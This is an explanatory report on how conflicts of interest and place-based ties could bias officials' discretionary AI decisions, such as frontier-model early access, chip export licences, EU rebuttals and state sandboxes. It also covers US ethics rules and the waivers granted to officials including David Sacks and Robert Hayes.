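# Conflicts of interest and place-based ties in discretionary AI licensing and exemptions

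## Which AI decisions are left to officials' judgement, and what counts as a tie?

AI licensing means requiring a government's permission to release an AI model or to buy the chips that train and run it. Few countries have a formal licence for AI models. But since June 2026, US officials have had a say in which companies may use the most capable new models before the public can. The US Commerce Department has also decided for several years which foreign buyers may have the most advanced chips. The European Union puts extra duties on developers of the largest models, but lets a developer argue that its model should be exempt. Utah and Texas suspend some of their rules for firms they select.

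These decisions are worth a great deal to the firms concerned. The officials who make them own shares, have former employers and may want a job in the industry later. They may also care how the place they come from does. Researchers have long asked whether such ties bias regulators' decisions, and have measured this in auditing, building safety, bank supervision, drug approval and tariff exemptions. Nobody appears to have measured it for AI, where the decisions are still few and many are secret.

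### The terms

A discretionary decision is left by law to an official's judgement, so two similar applicants can lawfully get different answers. A tax inspector who applies a published rate has almost no discretion, while an official whose only instruction is to serve the national interest has a lot. Most AI rules fall between these two, and rules built around a fixed number often also contain wording that is open to interpretation.

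When an AI rule uses a hard number, it is usually a compute threshold, an amount of computing power, used in training or supplied by a data centre, above which the rule applies. Legislators like such thresholds because computing power is easier to measure than danger. A threshold leaves officials little freedom to decide whom the rule covers, but it does not settle what happens when a firm exceeds it and asks for leniency.

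If the official agrees, the firm gets a regulatory exemption, which is permission not to follow a rule. People often call this a waiver, so it can be confused with an ethics waiver, which allows an official to work on a matter despite having a financial interest in it. One case can involve both, as when an official who owns shares in a chip company gets an ethics waiver and then signs that company's exemption.

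An official with such shares has a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could influence a public decision, whether or not it does. Someone can have a serious conflict and still decide every case correctly. The usual precaution is recusal, which means that the official withdraws from a decision in which he or she has an interest.

A personal tie links an official to a firm through money, employment, family, friendship or political support. A place-based tie links them through a shared birthplace, a former office or constituency, or a stake in the local economy where the firm operates. Place can also be a published legal criterion, which any applicant can read and object to. Under the US chip rule of November 2026, for example, companies with a US headquarters are exempt from a licence requirement that applies to their competitors in five countries. But no rule mentions a place-based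 tie, such as an official coming from the applicant's town or having once represented it.

### Why a tie alone proves nothing

Suppose a licensing official, Maria Keller, receives applications for the same restricted chips from two data-centre companies, Alder and Birch. Keller grew up in Alder's home town and once worked beside its head of security. She approves Alder's application in three weeks. Birch waits five months and gets its licence with extra conditions.

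Keller's quick approval of Alder may be favouritism, meaning more lenient treatment because of a tie rather than the merits of the application. Researchers also have to take seriously the information channel, in which tied applicants do better because the official knows more about them. Keller has watched Alder's head of security at work and has good reason to trust the company's stock records, whereas for Birch she has to wait for an outside audit. If that explains the difference, the quick approval was correct and the tie improved the decision.

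If Alder instead waits five months and Birch three weeks, the tie may still have affected the outcome. Keller may fear appearing to favour a home-town firm and demand documents that she would never ask of a stranger. Or she may have heard from her old colleague that Alder loses track of its stock. Tied and untied firms could therefore fare equally well on average even if officials favour some tied firms and treat others harshly.

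Later events can help to separate these explanations. If tied firms lose more chips to smugglers after approval than untied firms do, the officials were probably too easy on them. This comparison of later harm among approved applicants with and without ties is called an outcome test. The test needs many approvals to have much statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a bias of a given size if it exists. It also requires someone outside the agency to know which firms were approved, who decided and what happened next. AI regimes differ a good deal in how much of this an outsider can find out.

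### Early access to frontier models in the United States

No US federal statute requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model. Instead, there is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and leaves officials room for judgement at several points.

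The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The director bases this decision on a secret benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The threshold on that benchmark is also secret, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points out that the order never defines the term.

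Under the order, a developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that get the model early, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that press accounts tend to describe. Developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select the partners. The order names two purposes for the selection, secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but no criteria. Almost any bank, hospital group or software company could claim to serve those purposes, and many would like to be selected. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

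Officials had 60 days to work out the details in a "voluntary framework". On 4 August White House staff briefed a small group of companies on the framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Officials have not published it, so outsiders depend on what people at or near the meetings told reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, and the last two criteria are not clearly defined. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, heard much the same from a person familiar with the briefing. If these reports are right, the framework's test is looser than the order's, which depends on measured cyber capabilities.

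The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The companies that make them therefore face fewer obstacles, but some told Nolan that customers may drift toward closed models that look "government-approved". Companies not invited to the August meetings had no text to check any of this against.

Axios also reported that various administration officials will carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge. This may be the most awkward feature of the arrangement for anyone looking into ties, because nobody can examine an official's interests, or ask for a recusal, without knowing which official decides.

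The non-profit Protect Democracy has tried to get the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Its lawyers told a federal court in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that neither the names of the trusted partners nor the criteria for choosing them were public. They argued that the order makes only the benchmarking secret, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had shown it to private companies. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

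The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account by a small news site that links to the government's letter, counts 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July 2026, and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access. So officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the framework had its final text. The government said it withheld the names because the partners come from confidential customer lists that the labs submitted. A company therefore seems to need a place on a lab's list before any official considers it, so ties to the lab could matter as much as ties to the government.

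A rejected company has no appeal. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The company might sue under some other law, but it would first have to show that someone had made a decision about it.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics reply that such a requirement exists in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could treat a request as optional after the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline and OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request, both within weeks of the order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier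 AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early users, while the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The complaint comes from both the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. Thierer spoke to the press of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The disclaimer is clear enough on the legal point, and no licence exists. This makes favouritism harder to study, because a licensing statute normally brings an application form, a deadline and a written refusal, which a voluntary scheme does not need. The Center's article offers hypothetical abuses that an outsider could not detect. Officials might clear one party's national committee before an election and not the other's, or hold back a model when the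 president's family has invested in its competitor. The article presents no evidence that either has happened. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, still raised the questions of which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

Semafor's *View* argued for secrecy on the grounds that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for cyber attack and defence and which any government would want to keep private. This is a good argument for keeping test results secret, but a weaker one for the criteria officials use to pick partners, because an adversary could do little with them.

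An independent record of model quality would at least let outsiders compare officials' decisions with the merits of the models. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre used to publish research that might have served this purpose. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has stopped publishing it and that, according to two former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

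### Chips for foreign data centres

Export control, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is a much older system with forms and procedures. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best US chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centres, and the rule is mainly meant to stop that.

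Its threshold uses a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's basic step is the multiply-accumulate, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second at peak) × (bit length of the numbers)

and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 495 × 16 comes to about 15,800. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. By the count in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 758 H100s are enough to pass that line, or 223 of Nvidia's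 newer B300s. The size of the data centre is irrelevant. What counts is the computing power that it supplies to those companies, including through other linked sites.

The rule leaves little to officials' judgement until somebody applies for a licence. An exporter has to collect proof of who the data centre's customers are, and if the data centre will not supply it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. But BIS will review licence applications "case-by-case". The legal commentary *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (Legal 500, 2026) lists among the rule's open questions which factors BIS will consider, and what happens to a data centre that already serves Chinese customers, applies for a licence and has no answer when its 90-day grace period ends.

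BIS can write criteria, as it did in an earlier chip rule. That rule made exports to China depend on conditions that included independent testing of the product in the United States, sufficient security at the recipient, and no loss of manufacturing capacity for US customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Whether security is "sufficient" is still a matter of opinion, but a refused applicant could at least point to the conditions it had met.

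For other destinations, the rule sets the official's starting point. Applications for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil get case-by-case review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) does name considerations for these applications, namely the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Direct sales to the embargoed countries face a presumption of denial, with a narrow exception for weaker chips bound for China or Macau. Applications for the United Arab Emirates have a presumption of approval.

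The Emirates also have an exemption, which is better than a presumption. Legal 500 explained that no licence is necessary under the country requirement if the final recipient and all the users are on a list of approved entities in the export regulations. The list is public, but the reasons for including each company are not. A similar system covers chip designers. Unless a designer is "approved" or "authorized", the factories that make its advanced chips need a licence to transfer them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warned that companies from some friendly countries, notably Israel, cannot become "authorized" and depend entirely on approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

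BIS has other discretionary powers that involve no application. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by telling it that certain goods carry an unacceptable risk, and it can add countries to the list, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* noted. It has also announced that a 2023 rule always covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, though many firms had read it otherwise. BIS has invited those firms to report any violations, and officials will decide how to treat those that do and which of the others to pursue.

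A search for ties that covered only the Commerce Department would miss many of the people with influence over AI rules and licences. BIS, which is part of Commerce, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the phrase as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Individual licence applications normally also go to the departments of Defense, State and Energy.

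The export system handles reasons and appeals better than the framework for frontier models does, though mainly for the applicant. When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it normally sends the applicant its reasons, as far as security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal to the under secretary in charge of BIS, whose decision is final. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing from the general law on judicial review, so a court will rarely examine the merits. The Act also protects the information in applications from disclosure. The public sees aggregate statistics and the occasional press release, and a company whose competitor won a licence usually won't learn why.

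### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act also starts with a numerical threshold, but for training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). For a typical language model, a common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would exceed it.

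The EU figure is a total number of operations, while the American one is a computing speed. A cluster of 758 H100s, enough to pass the American figure of 12 million aggregate TPP, would take a little over a year to reach the EU figure of 10^25 operations if it ran at 40 percent of its peak.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. Article 52 lets the provider attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission has discretion to accept or reject these arguments, but the burden is on the provider, and a successful rebuttal is meant to be rare.

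The Commission also has discretion to designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists criteria for this decision, such as the model's size, its benchmark results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, whose judges do not work for the Commission.

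EU law obliges the Commission to give the provider its reasons. Article 52 requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but it does not require similar publication of the provider's arguments or the Commission's replies. If the Commission rejects a rebuttal, the model goes on the list. A model whose rebuttal is accepted is left off, just as if it had never reached the threshold, so there is no public trace of the lenient decisions, in which favouritism would show.

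The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. The amendments to the AI Act that it proposed in November 2025, mainly to delay duties on high-risk systems, included no changes to the threshold or the right of rebuttal.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a government temporarily suspends or softens rules for selected firms so that they can try out a product. Every admission is a regulatory exemption, and the scheme depends on choosing which firms receive one.

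The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 and that is not yet law, would create a regulatory sandbox for US federal rules. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from a regulation that hinders its AI product. It would explain the benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce those risks. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule. Relief would last two years and could be renewed up to a total of ten. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. A competitor or consumer group that objected to an approval would have no equivalent appeal. The appeal process would also move the final decision from a specialist regulator to an office close to the president, where political ties are more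 likely to matter. The bill provides for regular reports to Congress on the rules that officials had waived.

Since 2024, Utah has let its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual companies, and the legislature has extended the underlying law to July 2027. An agreement might lower the fines for a breach or give the company time to correct a problem before any penalty. Under the statute, an applicant needs technical competence, enough money, a plan to monitor risks, and a product whose likely benefit to consumers may outweigh those risks. The office decides whether a benefit is substantial enough. The state has published agreements, so anyone can read what a company received. One of them allows Doctronic, a health company, to use AI to renew routine prescriptions.

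The Texas scheme began on 1 January 2026, when the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it with an advisory council appointed by the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state house. An approved company may test a system for up to 36 months without some of the licences it would otherwise need, and the attorney general may not prosecute the company for breaking a rule the state has suspended. The Act's core prohibitions still apply. Companies report every quarter to the department, which sends the legislature an annual report.

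Neither state guarantees admission, so a rejected company has little basis for a lawsuit. Both states also want to attract and keep AI companies. The officials who decide on admission have a stake in the local economy as part of their job, which makes a place-based tie hard to avoid or to treat as improper.

### The decisions compared

The table lists decisions from most to least room for judgement. The order is approximate, especially in the middle.

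| Decision | Who decides | Left to judgement | Visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of trusted partners (US) | Officials not publicly identified, with the labs | Nearly everything; no published criteria | Almost nothing; names and framework withheld |
| Designation of a covered frontier model (US) | NSA director | Much; secret benchmark and threshold | Very little |
| Licence for chips to a data centre above 12 million aggregate TPP (US) | BIS, with other departments | Much; threshold fixed, grounds for approval open | Rule public, individual decisions confidential |
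| SANDBOX Act exemption (US, bill only) | Agency, then White House office on appeal | Much; risks and benefits to weigh | Reports to Congress |
| Texas sandbox | Department of Information Resources | A fair amount | Annual report to the legislature |
| Utah mitigation agreement | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | A fair amount; criteria in statute | Good; published agreements |
| Rebuttal of systemic risk above 10^25 operations (EU) | European Commission | Little; narrow exception, burden on provider | Listed models public, successful rebuttals not |

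## What ties do officials who decide on AI have, and what do ethics rules allow?

Two federal ethics rules matter most for US officials who decide on AI: a criminal statute about financial interests and a broader but weaker rule about appearances. The government can excuse an individual from the statute with an ethics waiver, and it has done so for at least two people who work on AI policy.

### The criminal statute

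Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to work on a government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Each part of the offence has a technical meaning.

To commit the offence, an official must have participated "personally and substantially". Approving, refusing, recommending or advising on a licence all count, so an adviser with no power to approve or refuse one can still be guilty.

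The official must also be working on a "particular matter". The term covers applications, contracts and investigations, which have named parties, as well as decisions about an identifiable group, such as an industry. Under the government's regulations, for example, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter, but a change in how all businesses calculate depreciation for tax is not. By the same reasoning, a chip licence for one data centre is a particular matter involving specific parties. A rule for all exporters of advanced chips is a "particular matter of general applicability", because it has no named parties but concerns one industry. A broad national strategy for technology may fall outside the statute.

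The matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's finances, according to *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), a regulation from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch. Permission for Nvidia to sell chips in a large new market has a fairly direct effect on Nvidia's shareholders. It may also help a small software company if more chips eventually make computing cheaper, but that depends on much else happening first. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether an official who owns stakes in several hundred start-ups meets this test.

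The statute counts the official's own interests and those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation the official serves as a director or employee, and any firm with which the official is negotiating a job. The Office of Government Ethics has made general exceptions for diversified funds and small holdings. The limit for publicly traded shares has long been $15,000 in a matter with named parties and somewhat more in a matter of general applicability.

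Prosecutors do not have to prove favouritism. An official who refuses a licence to a company in which he owns shares commits the same offence as one who approves it. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the official acted wilfully. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two under the statute for the 2026 fiscal year.

Section 202 of the same title defines the terms to exclude the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges. Section 208 therefore does not restrict President Trump's decisions on AI, whatever his family's businesses own. It also does not apply to the state officials who run the Utah and Texas sandboxes, because state ethics law governs them. Employees of the AI labs are not covered either, although the labs' customer lists seem to determine which companies the White House considers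 for early access to new models.

### The appearance rule, and ties of place

The appearance rule covers officials who have no financial interest in a company but might not seem impartial, such as someone who left a chip company last month, sold all their shares in it and now judges its competitors' applications. Under *Personal and business relationships* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials should consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. If so, they should stay out of the matter unless their agency authorises them to take part. A breach can lead to discipline but is not a crime.

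The rule's specific triggers are a household member's financial interest and a "covered relationship" with a party to the matter or the party's representative. Covered relationships include those with business partners, close relatives and any employer the official left within the past year. Both triggers apply only to matters with named parties. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, a staff guide from the US public health agency, lists permits and licences among such matters and excludes general rulemaking. A former Nvidia employee might therefore have to stay out of decisions on Nvidia's licence application but could help write the rule under which every chip company applies.

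President Biden's appointees also had to sign a pledge that, for two years, kept them out of matters with named parties involving a former employer. The White House (2023) published a list of the people it excused. One of them, Aviva Aron-Dine, could work with her former employer, a think tank, on policy but not on contracts or grants that affected its finances. Trump revoked the order behind the pledge on his first day back in office.

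Maria Keller, the imaginary licensing official, grew up in Alder's home town and once worked beside its head of security. She owns no shares in Alder, so section 208 does not apply. Having once worked with someone does not normally create a covered relationship, and neither does growing up in a company's home town. She could handle the applications from Alder and its competitor Birch without telling anyone about either tie.

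The rules could still apply to her in two ways. An official who worries about a circumstance that the appearance rule does not list should use the same process to decide whether to step aside. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a supervisor may also give the work to someone else because of concerns about impartiality that the rule does not cover. Both depend on somebody knowing about the tie and thinking that it matters.

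| Tie to the applicant | Section 208 | Appearance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by the official, a spouse or a minor child | Applies above small limits | Adds other household members, in matters with named parties |
| Job offer under negotiation | Applies | Applies in matters with named parties |
| Job that ended within the past year | Does not apply | Applies in matters with named parties |
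| Job that ended earlier | Does not apply | Only if someone raises it |
| Friendship or political support | Does not apply | Usually only if someone raises it |
| Home town or former constituency | Does not apply | Only if someone raises it |
| Land near the project | Applies if its value would change directly | Mostly a matter for section 208 |

Federal standards of conduct forbid giving preferential treatment to any private organisation and using public office for friends' private gain. These bans would cover an official who favoured a home-town firm. But someone would first have to prove the favouritism, whereas section 208 applies as soon as an official with a financial tie takes part in the matter.

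According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the Interior Department's inspector general found that Ryan Zinke, secretary in Trump's first term, had improperly assisted a development in his home town. Zinke called the investigation a political attack. The project also involved a foundation that Zinke had helped to set up, so he had a personal tie as well as a place-based one.

### Selling, stepping aside or getting a waiver

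An official with a conflict can sell the asset, which ethics lawyers call divestment. Nominees for Senate-confirmed posts usually promise this in a written agreement. In one such agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics, a former senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company, agreed to sell his shares within 90 days of confirmation. Until then, he would recuse himself from matters affecting the company unless he got a waiver. Recusal costs the official no money, but it works badly for someone whose whole job is AI and who owns stakes in much of the AI industry.

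The remaining option is an ethics waiver under section 208(b)(1). The official describes the matter and the financial interest to whoever is responsible for the appointment. That person may then decide, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers*) lists factors for this decision, including the type of interest, its dollar value, the potential profit or loss, the holding's share of the official's total assets, the sensitivity of the matter and the government's need for the official.

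The ethics waiver is therefore a discretionary decision too, made by the agency that appointed the official. That agency must consult the Office of Government Ethics only "when practicable", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation and notification regarding waivers*. Anyone may ask for a copy of the waiver, though the agency can remove information that freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure.

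Waivers are common among special government employees, who are temporary staff, often outside experts. They may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period while keeping a private job and salary. Section 208 applies to them, but the disclosure rules are looser, and not all of them have to file a public list of their finances, according to CREW's *If White House employees are working for free, what are they getting*. Administrations of both parties have granted them waivers. On the first day of Biden's presidency, his White House counsel, Remus (2021), used the same statutory formula in *Limited Waiver Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 208(b)(1)* to let Andrew Slavitt, a special government employee, advise on Covid.

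### David Sacks's two waivers

The best-documented AI case is that of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's "AI and crypto czar" in January 2025. He had been an early executive at PayPal and had co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups. In 2024 he hosted a fund-raiser for Trump that brought in $12 million. He joined the government as an unpaid special government employee, on condition that he could continue at Craft.

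The first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covers cryptocurrency. It is less relevant to AI, but more of its reasoning is public. According to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025), Sacks and Craft had owned Bitcoin and two other cryptocurrencies, and Sacks had shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood and interests in more than 90 venture funds. They had sold over $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was Sacks’s own.

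He kept hard-to-sell shares in private crypto companies. BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients, made up about 2.5 percent of his total assets, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin, about 1.1 percent. White House lawyers put these private holdings at under 3.8 percent of his investment assets. They accepted that his work could change the value of the holdings but judged the percentage too small to affect his integrity.

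They then waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to a quotation in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks could therefore work on a law for all issuers of digital currency, but that wording would not cover an application from BitGo alone.

The second waiver concerns AI. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (New York Times, 2025) dates both waivers to March, but *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates this one to June. Axios reported that the White House posted it online on 13 June. Sacks was selling, or had sold, his stakes in the largest AI developers and data-centre owners, including Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. He had also begun to sell interests in about 90 venture funds. The White House said he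 had started or completed sales of over 99 percent of the holdings that might raise a concern.

The White House's figure depends on which holdings it thought might raise a concern. The Times went through the disclosures and counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still had, directly or through Craft, and linked at least 449 of them to AI. White House lawyers had classed only 11 of those as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, including Palantir and firms with "AI" in their names. The lawyers wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in any material way in their core business, but that many probably would.

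The Times relied partly on what companies promote on their websites, and by 2025 nearly all software companies probably advertised some AI feature. Neither count measures the value of the investments. But the White House lawyers were excusing Sacks from a statute about future financial effects, and they expected many of these companies to become AI businesses. Classing them as ordinary software companies made his exposure to AI policy look smaller than the lawyers expected it to become.

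The waivers let Sacks advise on policy for both industries while remaining an investor in them. He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan and argued for looser limits on chip exports. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that none of his holdings benefited from the large chip deal he negotiated with the United Arab Emirates. He also remained on the board of Glue, a start-up with an AI-assisted chat product. Section 208 attributes a company's financial interests to its directors, so this tie was closer than a small shareholding. Hoffman said he stayed on the board because the rules allowed it.

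### The critics and Sacks's reply

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, has been the most detailed critic. She told Loizos that the crypto waiver contained no dollar amounts and that a percentage is a poor measure for someone as rich as Sacks. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, cited an estimate that put his net worth at $2 billion. If his investment assets were about that large, even 3.8 percent of them would be about $76 million.

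Clark's second objection is stronger because it rests on the text of the regulations, which require officials to consider potential profit as well as present value. Clark argued that the White House had not considered potential profit. Venture investors expect most of their companies to be worth little and a few to be worth a great deal. A stake that is 1 percent of someone's assets today could be his largest asset in five years, particularly if government policy favours it.

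Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) carried an interview in which Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. The comparison fairly describes the legal effect, at least for the matters that a valid waiver covers, but it makes waivers sound more unusual than they are. The same article described them as routine paperwork for special government employees. Clark found these two unusually broad.

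Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Office of Government Ethics to ask how far it had been involved in the crypto waiver. She pointed out that the waiver recorded a consultation with the office but not the office's opinion, and left the final decision to the White House. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director about a month before the waiver. Warren also wrote that Sacks's disclosure form was confidential, so the public could not check the percentages.

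A second letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) and seven other members of Congress, questioned whether Sacks was still a temporary employee. If he had worked for the government every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July 2025. According to the White House, he counted only the days he worked as czar, and he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. Neither he nor the White House has published a count.

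Sacks replied on his podcast that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". This is plausible, because he sold his xAI stake before the company raised $20 billion in January 2026. Special government employees also cannot postpone the tax on gains from assets they sell to comply with ethics rules, as permanent officials often can. But he could have given up large gains on xAI and still had a reason, through the shares he kept, to want policy that favored the other 449 companies.

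He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Hoffman instead said that the office had decided which types of AI company he should sell. The crypto waiver, as Warren quoted it, shows only that the White House consulted the office. The office's own advice would show whether its role went further.

Shontell, the editor of *Fortune*, defended the arrangement, arguing that the government needs people who understand AI and that such people usually have a financial stake in it. She accepted that Sacks and his friends would benefit if he did the job well, but thought this a minor drawback compared with the value of his competence. Sacks told her that think-tank experts lack a feel for how the industry works, which is a version of the information channel. The argument supports hiring an investor, but it is a much weaker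 reason for letting him keep his investments, because he would know just as much about the industry after selling them.

In March 2026 Sacks said he was no longer a special government employee, which ended his formal role as czar, according to AI Directory. He remains co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026). Special government employees on advisory committees can get a section 208 waiver more easily, because it requires only a finding that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Section 208 does not cover a private citizen who advises the president. In May, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported on his part in the postponement of an executive order. By then it was no longer obvious which of these rules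 applied to him.

### xAI shares at the Patent Office and the Pentagon

Robert Hayes worked directly under Musk at xAI and then joined the US Patent and Trademark Office, part of the Commerce Department, in September 2025. He became the patent office's acting chief AI officer. In November the office gave him an ethics waiver that let him keep 22,100 xAI shares, as Schwenk reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok Has Friends in High Places*. The shares were worth less than $1 million at the end of October, before xAI's $20 billion funding round.

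The Patent Office justified the waiver by saying that Hayes could not sell all his xAI shares because the company restricts transfers. This explains why he still had shares but not why he should work on matters that affect them. The statutory test is whether an interest is too small to influence the official, and officials who hold an asset they cannot sell usually recuse themselves. Richard Painter, President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, called the waiver "highly unusual" and noted that it also lets Hayes take part in matters affecting the whole AI industry.

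Hayes runs the office's own use of AI and informs US and international policy on intellectual property, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Robert Hayes*. He does not license models or chips, but the policy he informs could be worth a lot to xAI, since AI developers have a large stake in how the law treats their training data and their models' output.

At least one other official was able to sell xAI shares. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, oversees its negotiations with AI companies. According to The Guardian's *US defense official overseeing AI reaped millions selling xAI stock*, he sold a private stake in early 2026, after the Pentagon had entered an agreement with xAI, at a profit of up to $24 million. His shares may have had different restrictions from those of a former employee like Hayes. The ethics records document his stake and its sale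 but do not establish that he gave xAI better terms than its competitors.

### The Interior Department and the wider administration

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has influence over AI because his department manages a large part of the country's public land and has offered some of it for data centres. ProPublica reported that much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Save Our Parks, a campaign group that opposes the use of public land for data centres, estimates that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of this is in AI companies. The range is wide because officials report their assets in broad bands. The group identified AI companies from their marketing materials, so its estimate has the same weakness as the Times' count for Sacks.

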